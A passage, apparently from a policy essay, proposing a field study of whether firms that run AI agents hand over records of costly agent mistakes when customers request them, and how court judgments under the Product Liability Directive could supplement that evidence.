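How much the law needs to compel operators depends on how often they hand over records voluntarily, and there seems to be no good data on this. Researchers could collect some by having test customers deal with several hundred firms that run agents, in Italy and in countries without a similar law, and secretly keep a complete copy of each exchange. In half of the cases, the customers would look for exchanges in which the agent had made a mistake that cost them money. They would then ask each firm for its record of what the agent did. Some requests would be ordinary letters, while others would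 cite either a term in the firm's contract or, where one exists, the claimant's legal right to disclosure. The researchers would measure how many firms replied within a month and how much of the exchange each reply left out.

Kokalari's side of the argument would look much stronger if firms handed over embarrassing records almost as often after an ordinary letter or a reference to the contract as after a legal demand. If they sent the harmless records and lost the embarrassing ones, contracts and reputation would not be enough.

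Courts could supply the rest of the evidence. The Product Liability Directive requires countries to publish final appeal judgments, and the Commission must review the law by December 2030. Those judgments will leave out cases that settle or end in a lower court, which is probably most cases. National courts would therefore need to record how long each disclosure request involving an AI system took to answer and whether the log still existed.
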